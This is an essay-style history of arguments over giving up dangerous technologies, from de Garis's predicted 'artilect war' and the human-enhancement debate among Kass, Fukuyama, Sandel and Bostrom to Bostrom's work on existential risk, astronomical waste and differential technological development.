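Michael Dertouzos, a computer scientist at MIT, doubted that anyone could choose what to relinquish. According to the Foresight Institute's *MIT's Dertouzos replies to Bill Joy*, he said people still can't tell whether cars have been good or bad on balance, and asked how Joy could expect them to judge inventions in advance. That is a good reason not to ban technologies for having mixed effects, but a weaker one when the possible effect is extinction, because nobody needs to weigh every benefit of a technology to see that it shouldn't kill everyone.

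### De Garis and the war over superintelligence

Hugo de Garis, who led a project in Brussels to build an artificial brain, thought the argument would end in war. He had been writing about the subject since 1989, and called superintelligent machines "artilects", short for artificial intellects. In *Building Gods or Building Our Potential Exterminators?*, de Garis (2001) predicted that humanity would split into "Cosmists", who would want to build artilects almost as a religious duty, and "Terrans", who would want to forbid them. In *The Artilect War*, a draft of his book, de Garis (2001) has the Terrans argue that the only way to keep the risk at zero is never to build an artilect. The Terrans' position is relinquishment in the strict sense, but de Garis was imagining a future movement and did not belong to it.

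De Garis forecasts war because the Terrans can no longer win once artilects exist and so have to strike before anyone finishes building one. The Cosmists know this and arm themselves. His 2008 paper of the same title supports the forecast with a graph of deaths in major wars: one million in the Napoleonic Wars, 20 million in the First World War, and 50 to 100 million in the Second. He extended the curve to the late twenty-first century and got billions. Three wars are very little data to extrapolate from, and no war since 1945 has killed nearly as many people as the Second World War.

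De Garis used to ask his audiences whether humanity should build artilects despite the risk that they might wipe us out. The audiences usually split between 50/50 and 60/40, but he let them answer only yes or no. People who wanted to wait until an artilect could be made safe had no way to say so, and a forecast that leaves them out will naturally show two sides with nothing to negotiate.

De Garis said he was both a Cosmist and a Terran. He felt a duty to warn people but did not want work on artificial brains to stop, because for about thirty years they would be too useful for housework, teaching and much else. He ultimately thought that never building artilects would be a "cosmic tragedy", worse than human extinction, because a single one would be "worth" a trillion trillion trillion humans. That figure matches his estimate of how many times faster an asteroid-sized artilect could process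 information than a human brain, whose rate he put at 10^16 bits per second. If worth rose with processing speed, the best supercomputers of 2008, which he thought were close to the brain's rate, would already have been worth almost as much as a person. Yudkowsky also thinks that never building superintelligence would be a tragedy, but he would not trade humanity for it.

### What later writers kept

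By 2005 Joy and Kurzweil had found some common ground on viruses, with Kurzweil now supporting limits on publishing some knowledge and Joy supporting work on defences. Scientists had reconstructed the 1918 influenza virus, which killed 50 million people, and had published its genome online. Kurzweil and Joy (2005) condemned the publication in a joint New York Times article, *A recipe for destruction*. They argued that making the virus from its genome would be easier than building an atomic bomb from its design, because it needs no rare materials (passage reproduced in Boing Boing, 2005). They called for international agreements among scientific organisations to limit such publications and, as the Foresight Institute reported, for a "new Manhattan Project" to develop defences against new viruses.

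Later AI safety writers kept Joy's fear that more capable machines would displace people, and his point that nobody can take back a dangerous invention once others have copied it. Vinge had already expressed the fear of displacement, but Joy brought it to a much wider public. Few of these writers adopted Joy's remedy of relinquishment. The Singularity Institute instead looked for a way to make a superintelligence safe, and when it later campaigned for a halt, as MIRI, it wanted a temporary one. Since 2023, other writers have argued for never building superintelligence.

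Joy's claim that knowledge alone would be enough has also fit AI poorly so far. Training the most capable systems takes huge numbers of specialised chips, which only a few factories can make, and data centres that are hard to hide. In that respect AI resembles uranium more than a virus, and governments that wanted to stop the work could begin by counting chips. But a trained AI is a set of files, and anyone who obtained a copy could run it with far less equipment than it took to train.

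## 2001 to 2009: the debate over human enhancement

Joy and his critics mostly argued about whether people could give up a dangerous technology. In the same years, other writers asked whether people should want human enhancement even if it were safe. Human enhancement means using medicine or other technology to take healthy people beyond normal health. For example, a drug that slows memory loss is a treatment for a patient with Alzheimer's disease, but an enhancement for a lawyer with a good memory who takes it to prepare for a trial.

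Some enhancements were already on sale. *The Case Against Perfection* (Sandel, 2004) described a clinic in Virginia that sorted sperm so that couples could choose a child's sex, and students who borrowed Ritalin to do better in exams. American regulators had recently approved growth hormone for healthy children who were expected to be very short as adults. Companies were working on memory drugs, and biologists had made fruit flies live 50 percent longer by changing a single gene. The main participants in the debate knew that children with made-to-order talents were still hypothetical.

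*In Defense of Posthuman Dignity* (Bostrom, 2005) described two camps. Nick Bostrom, an Oxford philosopher and a founder of the World Transhumanist Association, put himself among the transhumanists, who wanted to let adults choose enhancements for themselves and their children. He listed as bioconservatives the physician and biochemist Leon Kass, the political scientist Francis Fukuyama, the health law specialist George Annas, the environmentalist Bill McKibben, and others who agreed on little else. The Harvard political philosopher Michael Sandel and the German philosopher Jürgen Habermas also opposed the genetic design of children. Many liberal philosophers who were not transhumanists disagreed with them. Robert Nozick, for example, had proposed a "genetic supermarket" in which parents would choose their children's traits without state involvement.

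### Kass on repugnance

In 1997, scientists in Scotland announced that they had cloned a sheep, Dolly, from an adult sheep's cell. Most people found the idea of cloning humans revolting but could not say why. Kass (1998), in *The Wisdom of Repugnance*, conceded that "revulsion is not an argument" and that people now calmly accept things that used to disgust them. But he thought that in crucial cases disgust expresses a wisdom that people can't fully put into words. One of his examples was incest between a father and a consenting adult daughter. Someone who objects only that the couple's children might inherit a disease has missed most of what is wrong with it, since that objection would not apply if the couple were infertile. Kass concluded that the burden of proof is on anyone who dismisses such a widespread feeling as timidity or superstition.

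Critics nicknamed this appeal to disgust the "yuck factor", and BioEdge's *Yelping at the yuck factor* reports that they were still attacking it more than a decade later. Their best evidence is disgust's poor record. Many people once felt it at marriages between people of different races. Bostrom recalls that critics of in vitro fertilisation in the 1970s wrongly expected the children to suffer severe psychological damage when they learned how they were conceived. Disgust may be a reason to look for something wrong with a practice, but that reason weakens if a thorough search finds nothing.

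Kass argued that a human clone would be the twin of his own "father" and would grow up in the shadow of a life already lived. He also thought cloning would turn having children into a kind of manufacture. He argued that nobody could ethically find out whether it was safe, because the first attempts would be experiments on children who could not consent. Dolly the sheep was the only live birth from 277 transferred nuclei. If Kass was right, a ban on cloning "until someone shows it is safe in humans" would never end. Still, experiments on other animals could reduce the risk a great deal, and the first attempts at in vitro fertilisation also involved children who could not consent.

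President Clinton's bioethics commission recommended a three-to-five-year legal ban on cloning a child, in effect a pause. In *Preventing a Brave New World*, Kass backed a bill with no expiry date. He hoped it would give people some control, for the first time, over the powers leading to a "post-human" future. The House passed a reintroduced version of the bill in 2001, but the Senate never did.

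### Kass on the worth of a finite life

Kass also argued that mortality is good for people. *L'Chaim and Its Limits*, a First Things essay adapted from a lecture he gave in Jerusalem in 2000, begins with people who say they want only a few more years. Almost anyone would welcome ten more healthy years, but they would also welcome the ten after that, and Kass could find no principle for deciding when to stop. He therefore treated the wish for a somewhat longer life as a wish never to die.

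Kass listed four benefits of mortality. First, it keeps people interested in life. He doubted that tennis players would enjoy playing 25 per cent more games, or that someone who had run Microsoft for a quarter of a century would know what to do next. Second, people take life seriously because time is short, whereas Homer's immortal gods live frivolous lives. Third, people love beautiful things more deeply because neither they nor the things will last. Fourth, only someone who can die can risk his life for others, so immortals could not be noble. Kass admired Odysseus, who turned down a goddess's offer of immortality because he wanted to go home to his wife.

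According to Kass, people really long for wisdom, goodness or God, and more years of the same life would not satisfy that longing. He saw children as the answer to mortality. The young, he argued, bring hope and boldness that most older people have lost even if their bodies are sound, and a generation that refused to die would leave its children no room.

Kass allowed that longer life might be simply good for learning, and that the best friendships could keep growing. These are large exceptions, because many people would spend a good part of their extra years on learning and friendship. His four benefits also don't depend on the present lifespan. Someone who expected to die at 200 would still have to choose what to do with her time, and could still give her life for a friend. The Bioethics Today post *Living Forever as Leon Kass* complained that he never explains why technologies that let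 people be human for longer would threaten their humanity.

Kass did have a reason for caution that doesn't depend on these benefits. He pointed out that conquering death is not something people could "try for a while" and then judge. *Extreme Prolongevity or the Dilemma of Vampires* (First Things, 2009), which shared his side of the debate, went further, doubting that anyone could choose mortality once it was optional. Today a woman of ninety can accept death as something that comes to everyone. If a treatment could keep her healthy indefinitely, accepting death would mean refusing the treatment, which would feel much more like suicide. So anyone who agrees with Kass has a strong reason to stop the research before people face that choice.

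### Fukuyama on human nature and equal rights

In *Our Posthuman Future* (2002), Fukuyama was concerned with politics more than with the good life. Liberal democracies give equal rights to people who are unequal in almost every respect. Fukuyama thought that if you strip away a person's race, sex, wealth, looks and talents, some essential human quality remains that entitles everyone to the same basic respect. He called it "Factor X" and identified it with the whole that reason, language and feeling make up together, not with any one of them. He argued that equal rights rest on this shared nature, that biotechnology could alter it, and that altering it might therefore destroy the basis of equal rights. A family that had bred for intelligence over several generations might start to think it deserved more votes than its neighbours, and the neighbours might find it hard to justify equal votes.

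Bostrom replied that moral respect is not a fixed quantity. Western societies had extended full moral status to men without property, women and people who were not white without taking it from anyone else, and he saw no reason why they could not extend it to posthumans. These examples are good evidence that societies can extend moral status to new groups, but weaker evidence about how a group much more capable than everyone else would behave, because none of the groups he cited had that advantage.

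Factor X has a more serious problem. If it depends on a person's abilities, newborn babies and people with severe brain damage may already have less of it, which Fukuyama didn't want to say. If it doesn't depend on abilities, it is hard to see how a better memory could take it away. He could answer that people have Factor X because they belong to a species whose typical members have these abilities. But then he would need to explain why belonging to a species matters so much, and his description of Factor X is too vague to help.

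In 2002, Annas, Lori Andrews and Rosario Isasi predicted that posthumans would see ordinary people as fit for slavery or slaughter, and that ordinary people would strike first if they could. They wanted a treaty to make human cloning and all inheritable genetic changes crimes against humanity. De Garis had forecast a similar war over intelligent machines. Bostrom thought it more likely that enhanced and unenhanced people would overlap, with no clear line dividing them into two sides. He noted that the tallest 90 per cent of the population could already gang up on the shortest 10 per cent, but they don't do so. Unlike most bioconservative arguments, the prediction of war concerns only what would probably happen, so its supporters ought to drop it if enhancement turned out to be peaceful.

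### Habermas on designed persons

In *The Future of Human Nature*, Habermas objected to parents choosing their children's traits genetically. A girl whose mother makes her practise the piano can argue and eventually quit, but she has no such way to reject a gene that her mother chose before she existed. Habermas feared that she might no longer see herself as the sole author of her life, or as her mother's equal, because her mother had designed her and she could never do the same in return. He made an exception for preventing serious diseases, because parents can assume that the child would have agreed.

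Sandel also opposed genetic enhancement, but he rejected the version of this argument that appeals to the child's freedom. He argued that nobody chooses her own genes, so a child whose parents leave them to chance is no freer than one whose parents pick them. Bostrom added that a healthier, more talented child would usually have more choices in life. He also thought that future people who disliked what their parents had done could use their better technology to undo it.

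These replies work well for good health or general intelligence, which are useful in nearly any life, but less well for a specific talent. Suppose two violinists choose an embryo for perfect pitch, and their son wants to be a carpenter. He can still become one, but his parents' disappointment may be hard to live with, and Habermas was concerned with that relationship. Even so, much of the harm would come from how his parents treated him. Some parents treat their children this way without biotechnology, and a ban on choosing genes would not stop them.

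### Sandel and McKibben: gifts, and enough

Sandel thought the usual objections to enhancement missed what was wrong with it. Richer families might get it first, but the state could pay for everyone. Enhanced athletes might have an unfair advantage, but some athletes already have better genes than others. He thought the problem was the "drive to mastery", the wish to remake nature, including human nature, to suit ourselves. In his view, people who give in to it lose the sense that their abilities are partly gifts, a sense he thought people could have whether or not they believed in God.

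Sandel predicted that enhancement would do three kinds of harm. Parents learn humility because they can't choose what kind of child they will love, and they would stop learning it. Responsibility would become crushing. A coach who now blames a basketball player for standing in the wrong place might one day blame him for being too short. Finally, people would feel less solidarity. Someone who knows her talent came from luck has a reason to share what she earns with the less lucky, but if her parents had paid for her talent, she might think she owed nobody anything. Sandel compared this to health insurance, which works because people don't know who will fall ill. If genetic tests could tell them, the healthy would leave and premiums would soar.

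Sandel's argument from solidarity is the easiest to test and has the most obvious reply. A woman whose parents bought her talent did no more to earn it than if she had inherited it by luck. She could still see that, as heirs to fortunes sometimes do, although many don't. Sandel's distinction between healing and enhancing is also less clear than his argument requires. He accepted medicine because it lets natural abilities flourish, but a vaccine gives a healthy child an immunity that nature did not provide. He was consistent about parenting, though, and thought that overbearing parents who push their children through endless tutoring and tennis camps show the same fault as parents who enhance their children genetically.

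McKibben's *Enough* (2003) argued that people in rich countries had reached a point where further improvement of their bodies and minds would take more from their lives than it added. He began with a marathon he had run, which mattered to him because he had nearly failed. A runner whose parents had engineered his muscles, he argued, could never be sure how much of the race was his own doing. Parents would also have to compete with each other, since the improvements they bought for one child would be out of date by the time they had another.

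Like Joy, McKibben wanted people to stop at a chosen point, and he tried to show that they could. His examples were the Amish, who decide together which machines to accept, and Japan, whose rulers let firearms fall largely out of use for more than two centuries after 1600. Japan is only a limited counterexample to Vinge's argument that no country could refuse an advance because its rivals would take it up. It was then at peace and had little contact with foreigners, and it rearmed quickly once Western warships appeared in the 1850s. The Amish are protected by a country that has not given up any technology for their sake. Both cases suggest that people can stop at "enough" as long as their neighbours are friendly or far away.

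It is hard to say where "enough" lies. Someone writing in 1800, when perhaps four children in ten died before their fifth birthday, might also have thought people had reached it. McKibben could reply that saving children is medicine, and that he did not object to medicine. But he would then be drawing the same line as Sandel, between healing and enhancing, and would have the same problem with vaccines.

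### What the President's Council concluded

President George W. Bush set up the President's Council on Bioethics in November 2001 and made Kass its chairman. Sandel and Fukuyama were members. The council's report on enhancement, *Beyond Therapy* (October 2003), became the most widely cited official statement of the bioconservative case. Its tone was milder than that of Kass's own essays. The council eagerly welcomed treatments for disease and said that it was not condemning biotechnology or the pursuit of happiness and excellence. It pointed out possible hazards to the public but did not call for a ban on enhancement.

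The council first considered the familiar worries about safety, fairness, equal access and freedom. It warned of a "biotechnologically improved 'aristocracy'", and of parents who would drug their children because everyone else did. It also gave the other side's answers, including that new products usually get cheaper and that the average American now lives a longer, healthier and more comfortable life than many dukes did a few centuries ago. It then argued that none of this addressed the main question. It compared people who complain that the poor won't get dangerous enhancements to diners who protest that the food is contaminated and the portions are too small.

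The President's Council on Bioethics had four remaining worries, which it called "essential sources of concern": respect for what nature has given us, the dignity of doing things by our own effort, identity, and whether these powers serve only part of what makes a life go well. A pill might make a man feel proud, for example, without his having done anything to be proud of. The council also expected people's desires to grow along with the means of satisfying them. The same is true of houses and salaries, and few people think it is a reason to ban them, but it does suggest that someone who plans to accept only a little enhancement may find it harder to stop than she expects.

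### Bostrom's defence of posthuman dignity

Bostrom thought that bioconservatives trusted nature far too much. Kass (2003) had written that people should respect "the special gift" of their own nature. Bostrom replied that nature's gifts include cancer, malaria and dementia, and that human nature is also the source of rape and genocide. He argued that posthumans could have dignity in the sense of a right to basic respect. They might also have more dignity than humans in the sense of excellence of character, which people already have in very different amounts. He allowed that some posthumans might become degraded, but he pointed out that some people already waste their lives, and that a free society tries to educate and persuade them before it takes away their choices.

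Kass had predicted that mastery over human nature would inevitably end in something like Aldous Huxley's *Brave New World*, where everyone is drugged and content. Bostrom replied that Huxley's characters are not enhanced at all, and that their rulers have deliberately stunted most of them. He thought the lesson was to stop would-be world controllers from taking away people's freedom to choose. That is a good answer to the idea that the state should design people, but a weaker one to Kass's worry that people would bring about such a world themselves by choosing pleasant drugs one at a time.

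He also accused his opponents of a double standard. If playing Mozart to pregnant women made their children more musical, he argued, nobody would try to ban it on the ground that the children might feel programmed. This charge applied less to Sandel, who could say that he disliked pushy parenting in every form.

Bostrom trusted free choice enough to let people choose smarter children for themselves, but he accepted that safety could justify restraint when someone might create a being capable of taking over the planet. He thought superintelligent machines might raise this concern in a few decades. He wrote that anyone who wanted to launch a supposedly friendly superintelligence should have to make "a strong case" that launching it would be safer than not launching it. He didn't say who would judge the case.

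### The reversal test

A year later Bostrom and the philosopher Toby Ord tried to show that many objections to enhancement came from status quo bias, an irrational preference for things as they are. *The Reversal Test* (Bostrom and Ord, 2006) began with evidence from psychology. In one experiment students received either a mug or a bar of chocolate at random and could then swap, and about 90 per cent kept what they had. At a Californian power company, most customers with unreliable electricity preferred to keep it at its lower price, while most with reliable electricity preferred to keep theirs. Either group might have had good reasons, but each group's preference closely matched what it already had.

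Their test works like this. Imagine a safe and cheap treatment that would raise everyone's IQ by five points, so that the average person would reach 105 on today's scale. A critic says that the world would be worse. People would get bored more easily, they would invent deadlier weapons, and nobody would gain an advantage, because everyone else would have improved too. Now ask the critic about a treatment that would lower everyone's IQ to 95. If she says that would be worse as well, she believes that the present level is better than the levels on both sides. Writing V(x) for how well things go when the average IQ is x, she is claiming that

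V(100) > V(105) and V(100) > V(95)

This makes 100 a local optimum. Very few points on a scale are local optima, and our intelligence did not evolve to make our societies go well, so it would be quite a coincidence if we were at one. Bostrom and Ord concluded that the critic must explain why we are. If she can't, we have reason to suspect status quo bias.

Their critic could offer several explanations, including that evolution has already tuned our intelligence, much as Yudkowsky had argued in "Algernon's Law". Bostrom and Ord replied that evolution tuned it for different conditions. Bigger brains needed food that people couldn't spare, and bigger heads killed mothers in childbirth, but most people now have enough food and surgeons can perform caesareans. Evolution also selects for traits that spread genes, which don't always make people happy.

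An opponent of enhancement might instead appeal to the cost of change. The United States keeps its old units of measurement, although metric ones are better, because switching would be expensive. Bostrom and Ord thought that the one-off costs of enhancement, such as rewriting school books, would be small beside a permanent gain. They answered worries about unknown risks by arguing that unknown benefits count too. They imagined a tribe of *Australopithecus*, early relatives of ours, debating whether to become as intelligent as modern humans. The tribe could not have foreseen literature or medicine. But *Australopithecus* no longer exists. A member of the tribe who, like Kass, cared about his own kind of life and not only about how much good the world would contain might reasonably have voted no.

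Finally, a critic with a person-affecting view might say that we have no duty to create cleverer people. Bostrom and Ord replied that most of us think it would be foolish to make ourselves less intelligent by eating lead paint, so we should either accept that a small increase in intelligence would be good for us or explain why it would not.

They then proposed a harder test, the double reversal test. Suppose a poison gets into the water supply and will slightly damage everyone's brain. Scientists have a safe gene therapy that would raise intelligence by just enough to cancel the damage, and nearly everyone would want to use it. Years later the poison starts to disappear. Because the therapy is permanent, people will end up more intelligent than before the accident if they do nothing. Almost nobody would say they should put new poison in the water to stay as they are. But doing nothing leads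 to the same result as using the therapy if there had never been any poison. Anyone who thinks this outcome is good after the poisoning needs a reason to think it would be bad without the poisoning.

This is a strong argument against people who oppose a modest rise in intelligence because of its consequences. It already counts the costs and risks of change, since the people in the story have to live with them too. Bostrom and Ord accepted that some changes fail the test. If everyone became four inches taller, they would need new clothes, cars and doorways and gain almost nothing, so it would be sensible to stay as we are. They also admitted that the test is less decisive for very large changes, because a wide range of values is more likely than a narrow one to contain a point beyond which any further increase makes things worse. Very large changes were the ones bioconservatives feared most.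 Steve Clarke, a philosopher in Australia, argued that the test applies in fewer circumstances than Bostrom and Ord thought, and that critics can meet its burden of proof in a way Bostrom and Ord had missed (Clarke (2016)).

Kass had faced a similar challenge before Bostrom and Ord named their test. A friend asked him whether, if humans had always reproduced by something like cloning, he would have defended that as natural and opposed the invention of sex. Kass answered that creatures without sex could never have become human, because desire for another person is what first draws an animal out of itself. Whether or not that is true, it is the kind of answer Bostrom and Ord asked for, because it gives a reason why the present arrangement is better instead of assuming it is.

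The Council wondered whether, if too long a life is bad, lifespans had already grown too long, but said that it would not wish to shorten them. Bostrom and Ord pointed out that it therefore owed its readers a reason why the present maximum was right. Kass's case for mortality does not give one, since it would apply equally well to a maximum of 90 or 200 years. Sandel did better because he seems to think that parents already control their children too much, and so would welcome less control. Bostrom and Ord accepted that he may pass their test.

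### Keeping things because they exist

Another reply draws on an argument by the socialist political philosopher G. A. Cohen that people have a reason to keep a valuable thing even when they could replace it with something slightly better. Suppose a museum could scrape the paint off a good picture and use the canvas for a marginally better one. Most people would refuse, because they value this particular picture and not only the amount of beauty on the wall. Cohen did not think this argument protected injustice, because an injustice isn't valuable, and he accepted that a large enough gain could outweigh the loss.

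Cohen's idea was affecting the enhancement debate before his essay on it appeared in print. The blogger Harry (2007) called himself "conservative in Cohen's sense" and said this had predisposed him to agree with Sandel. His post, *The Case Against Perfection*, was named after the book that grew out of Sandel's essay. In 2015 the philosopher Jacob Nebel used the idea to answer the charge of bias, arguing that a preference for the status quo can be rational when it comes from caring about valuable things that exist.

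If Cohen is right, someone can oppose both raising and lowering the average IQ without claiming that 100 is the best number. Suppose that raising the average to 105 would add three units of value to the world but destroy five units' worth of things people now cherish. Lowering it to 95 would both reduce the world's value and destroy things people cherish. That person should then stay at 100, although a world that had always been at 105 would have been better. This resembles the loss from switching to metric units, except that the loss is never recovered after the switch.

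It is hard to say, though, what would be lost in a rise of five points. A man who gets better at remembering names still has his marriage and his friends, and parents don't mourn what a daughter loses when she learns to read. Cohen's argument is much stronger against changes so large that nobody would still live anything like a present human life. Even then it gives only a reason for reluctance, which a great enough benefit could outweigh, so someone who accepted it might support enhancement and still feel that something valuable had gone.

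### When the technology works perfectly

Suppose that in 2009 a company had invented a pill that stopped ageing without side effects, and governments had offered it free to everyone on earth. Transhumanists, who worried about accidents, abuse and unequal access, would have had almost nothing left to object to. Kass would have objected as strongly as before, and perhaps more strongly, because a perfect pill would tempt more people. The Council made the general point that the most basic questions arise even if people can use the new powers safely.

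Evidence could have partly reassured some bioconservatives. Annas feared a war, and Fukuyama's concern for equal rights was partly about what enhanced people would do. But Kass and Sandel objected to what people were trying to achieve through enhancement, as did McKibben once people had enough, so no safety test could have ended the restraint they wanted.

They also differed about regret. A transhumanist who accepted a ban on the pill because it was dangerous would regret every later death from old age as a loss caused by the ban, and would want scientists to keep working until the pill was safe. Kass also saw the pill's appeal, and wrote that he wished no more of the people he loved would die. But he thought that granting this wish would make their lives worse, so a permanent ban would have denied him something he wanted but, in his view, nothing good. The disagreement returned when MIRI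 later proposed making people more intelligent as a way to solve alignment and so end a ban on superintelligence, because a bioconservative could support the ban but reject that way of ending it.

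## 2002 to 2020: the argument that never building would be a catastrophe

Kass thought that people would lose nothing good by never remaking themselves. In the same years Bostrom developed the opposite view, that permanently stopping at humanity's present abilities could be one of the worst possible disasters, even if everyone lived in comfort. His argument gave people who feared superintelligence a strong reason to delay it, but an equally strong reason to regret a permanent delay.

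### Disasters that people survive

Bostrom (2002), in *Existential Risks*, defined an existential risk as one where a bad outcome would either wipe out intelligent life from Earth or "permanently and drastically curtail its potential". A plague that killed half of humanity would not qualify if the survivors' descendants recovered within a few centuries, but a world where nothing important ever improved again might, even if nobody died early.

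He named his four classes of disaster after sounds. A "bang" is sudden extinction, perhaps through nuclear war or a badly programmed superintelligence. In a "crunch", humanity survives but never becomes posthuman. In a "shriek", it does, but the posthuman world is a poor version of what it could have been, perhaps because one selfish person has seized control. In a "whimper", a posthuman civilisation gradually loses nearly everything we value.

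A crunch could happen because the technology turned out to be too difficult, or because civilisation collapsed after using up the easily mined coal and oil it would need to rebuild. Bostrom also imagined a deliberate crunch, in which a religious or ecological movement took over the world, stopped technological progress, and used surveillance or mind control to prevent revolt. A permanent ban on superintelligence would come close to this if it were enforced by a world government too strong to overthrow. He thought crunches much less likely than bangs, though, and didn't want them to dominate people's thinking.

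*Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (Bostrom 2013) replaced these classes with more precise ones based on technological maturity, meaning a level of productivity and control over nature close to the highest feasible.

| Class in 2013 | What happens | Nearest class in 2002 |
|---|---|---|
| Human extinction | Humanity dies out before reaching technological maturity | Bang |
| Permanent stagnation | Humanity survives but never reaches technological maturity | Crunch |
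| Flawed realization | Humanity reaches maturity but wastes nearly all its value, with no way to put this right | Shriek |
| Subsequent ruination | Humanity reaches maturity with good prospects and later ruins them for good | Whimper, in part |

Bostrom's examples of what a mature civilisation could do include settling space, enhancing human biology and creating superintelligent minds. A humanity that never became able to do these things would count as permanently stagnant, however contented it was. He thought the loss could be about as serious as extinction.

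But a mature civilisation only has to be *able* to do these things. Suppose that in one world governments close every chip factory and forbid the research, so nobody ever learns how to build a superintelligence. In another, scientists know how to build a safe one, and people vote every year not to. Only the first world is permanently stagnant, because people in the second could quickly build a superintelligence if they changed their minds. The second world might still be a flawed realization, but to call it one we would have to judge that its people's choice wasted most of the good they could have done. Joy's proposal to limit the pursuit of knowledge would lead towards the first world.

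Bostrom accepted that an existential catastrophe could be beneficial if it prevented a worse one, so calling an outcome an existential catastrophe doesn't show that everyone should try to avoid it. For example, a transhumanist persuaded by Yampolskiy to vote for a permanent ban would be choosing stagnation to escape extinction. Bostrom also expected people to disagree about changes to human nature, and cited Kass and Fukuyama, but wrote that permanently ruling out any such change might itself be an existential catastrophe. The future Kass hoped for could therefore count as an existential catastrophe, as human extinction does.

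*Endgame Philosophy*, the opening chapter of the book *Calamity Theory*, criticises Bostrom's definition of existential risk for setting the bar so high that mass violence on a planetary scale falls into a lesser category. Bostrom had called the worst disasters so far, including the world wars, "mere ripples on the surface of the great sea of life". He had also said that they were tragic, and that an "endurable" disaster need not be acceptable. The distinction is useful, because people can learn only from the disasters they survive. But "potential" is not a neutral word, and later critics argued that the definition had a techno-utopian creed built into it.

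### Counting the lives

The claim that stagnation could be as bad as extinction rests on how much humanity might achieve. Bostrom (2003), in *Astronomical Waste*, estimated the cost of each second by which people put off settling the Virgo Supercluster, a group of galaxies that includes our own. He took it to contain about 10^13 stars, or ten trillion. With very advanced technology, people might use one star to power 10^42 calculations a second. He put the processing power of a human brain at 10^17 calculations a second or less. If a computer that did what a brain does would have a mind, the number of people who could be alive in the supercluster at once is

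10^13 × 10^42 ÷ 10^17 = 10^38

If each person lived for a century, every century of delay would lose 10^38 lives. A century has about 3 × 10^9 seconds, so the loss is roughly 3 × 10^28 lives a second, which Bostrom rounded up to 10^29. He repeated the calculation for readers who doubted that a computer could have a mind, this time assuming biological humans and ten billion people around each star, and still got more than ten trillion lives a second.

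On these figures, someone who brought the settlement of space forward by a single second would seem to have done more good than any charity in history. Bostrom thought this was the wrong lesson. Galaxies last for billions of years, so a delay loses only a small part of the time in which people could use them, while an existential catastrophe loses all of it. Suppose that the time available is a billion years. Then reducing the risk of catastrophe by one percentage point is worth as much as a hundredth of that time:

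0.01 × 1,000,000,000 years = 10,000,000 years

Bostrom said that reducing existential risk by one percentage point would be worth a delay of over ten million years. By his estimates, a thirty-year pause would lose 3 × 10^37 lives, while a future lasting a billion years would contain about 10^45. Someone who accepted his assumptions should therefore support the pause if it reduced existential risk by more than three millionths of one percentage point.

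The same reasoning makes permanent restraint look terrible. In a 2013 paper, Bostrom estimated that there would be 10^16 more lives if a billion people lived on Earth for another billion years, and at least 10^52 if people settled space and their minds ran on computers. Staying on Earth would therefore give humanity only one in every 10^36 of the lives it might have had, which by this measure is nearly as bad as extinction tomorrow. The Effective Altruism Forum's entry on *astronomical waste* notes that the term now usually means this failure to expand at all, although the title of Bostrom's earlier paper referred to delay.

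On this view, then, nearly all the harm of a ban comes from the chance that it never ends. Suppose that building a superintelligence now would carry a 10 per cent chance of extinction, and that a ban long enough for more research would cut this to 5 per cent. If the ban were sure to end, it would raise the chance of a good future from 90 to 95 per cent. If there were more than about a 5 per cent chance that it would last forever, building now would be better. But if the risk now is 95 per cent, which is closer to Yudkowsky's view, and research could still cut it to 5 per cent, the ban is the better choice even if it has a 90 per cent chance of never ending. MIRI can therefore consistently call permanent restraint a tragedy and campaign for a halt that might become permanent.

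### Which technologies should come first

In a 2002 paper, Bostrom wrote that it was probably impossible to prevent the development of a feasible technology with large commercial potential. A ban that is sometimes broken may be good enough for chemicals that damage the ozone layer, but a single breach could be fatal if the technology is a self-copying machine that can destroy the biosphere. He added that a ban would be especially hard to enforce on technologies that need no rare materials or large factories. Advanced AI has so far needed very large factories, so his doubts apply to it less strongly than to nanotechnology.

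Nick Bostrom thought people had more power over the speed and order in which technologies arrive than over whether they arrive at all. He proposed "differential technological development", which means slowing dangerous technologies and speeding up beneficial ones, especially those that protect people from the dangerous ones. For example, a government could fund vaccines and sensors that detect germs while trying to hold back biological weapons. The aim is to have defences ready before the threats arrive, which doesn't require anyone to give up a technology for good.

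The paper also described something much like a conditional ban. It considered a case in which a laboratory has just built an assembler, a machine that can make a wide range of objects atom by atom, and destructive replicators will be much easier to make than defences against them. Bostrom thought governments would then have to limit the uses of assemblers and monitor everyone closely until they had reliable defences. If a country refused to join and persuasion failed, he thought the others should be ready to use force as a last resort.

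He wanted superintelligence early and did not propose the same for it. He argued that people would have to face its dangers eventually, and that once built, it could advise governments and help build defences against nanotechnology, whereas nanotechnology would do little to make superintelligence safer. This argument is close to Yudkowsky's reason for hurrying in 1999, and it depends on superintelligence being equally dangerous whenever it arrives. If another twenty years of research would make it safer, building it early adds a risk that the 2002 paper left out.

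Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) gave much more weight to that cost. *Superintelligence 27*, a summary of part of the book for an online reading group, reports his conclusion that faster progress in computer hardware is probably bad from an impersonal point of view. With more powerful computers, programmers could build a superintelligence by brute force, without understanding it well. Small projects, which he expected to be less careful, would have a better chance of building one first. Once machines began improving themselves, people would have less time to react.

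The book also shows how hard differential development is in practice. A brain emulation is a computer model of a particular person's brain, detailed enough to think as they do. Emulations might be safer than an AI designed from scratch, because they could inherit human values. But a government that sped up emulation research might teach engineers just enough about the brain to build a brain-like AI that nobody understood, which Bostrom thought was probably worse than one designed from scratch. Even if emulation came first, someone might later build an AI, and humanity would have to survive two dangerous transitions.

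The case for slowing down also depends on how dangerous it is to wait. Bostrom distinguished "step risks", which come from making a transition, from "state risks", which build up for as long as people stay in a situation. A soldier crossing a minefield faces a step risk and may be safer walking slowly, while one standing under fire faces a state risk that grows every minute. Bostrom thought the state risk of the world before superintelligence was low compared with the step risk of the transition to it.

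The reading-group summary includes an objection to this from Kenzi Amodei. She argued that because nobody has seen any sign of an alien civilisation among some 10^22 visible stars, something must stop nearly all of those stars from producing one, and it may still lie ahead of us. It probably isn't superintelligence, since a rogue superintelligence would spread through space as visibly as its makers would have. She concluded that we should worry more about other dangers, including unknown ones that come before AI. Her argument is ingenious but weak evidence, because the obstacle may equally lie behind us. As the 2002 paper had noted, the first life on Earth, or the first complex cells, may have been an extraordinary piece of luck.

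Bostrom also had a general reason to think that delay was the most anyone could achieve, which he called the technological completion conjecture. It grew out of his paper *The Future of Humanity* (2009). According to the Effective Altruism Forum's entry on the *technological completion conjecture*, people will eventually obtain every technological capability the laws of physics allow, as long as scientific and technological development continues. If this is right, a country can't permanently avoid one technology while it continues with all the others. Each advance in chips, mathematics and brain science would make superintelligence easier to build, until a small group could do it in secret.

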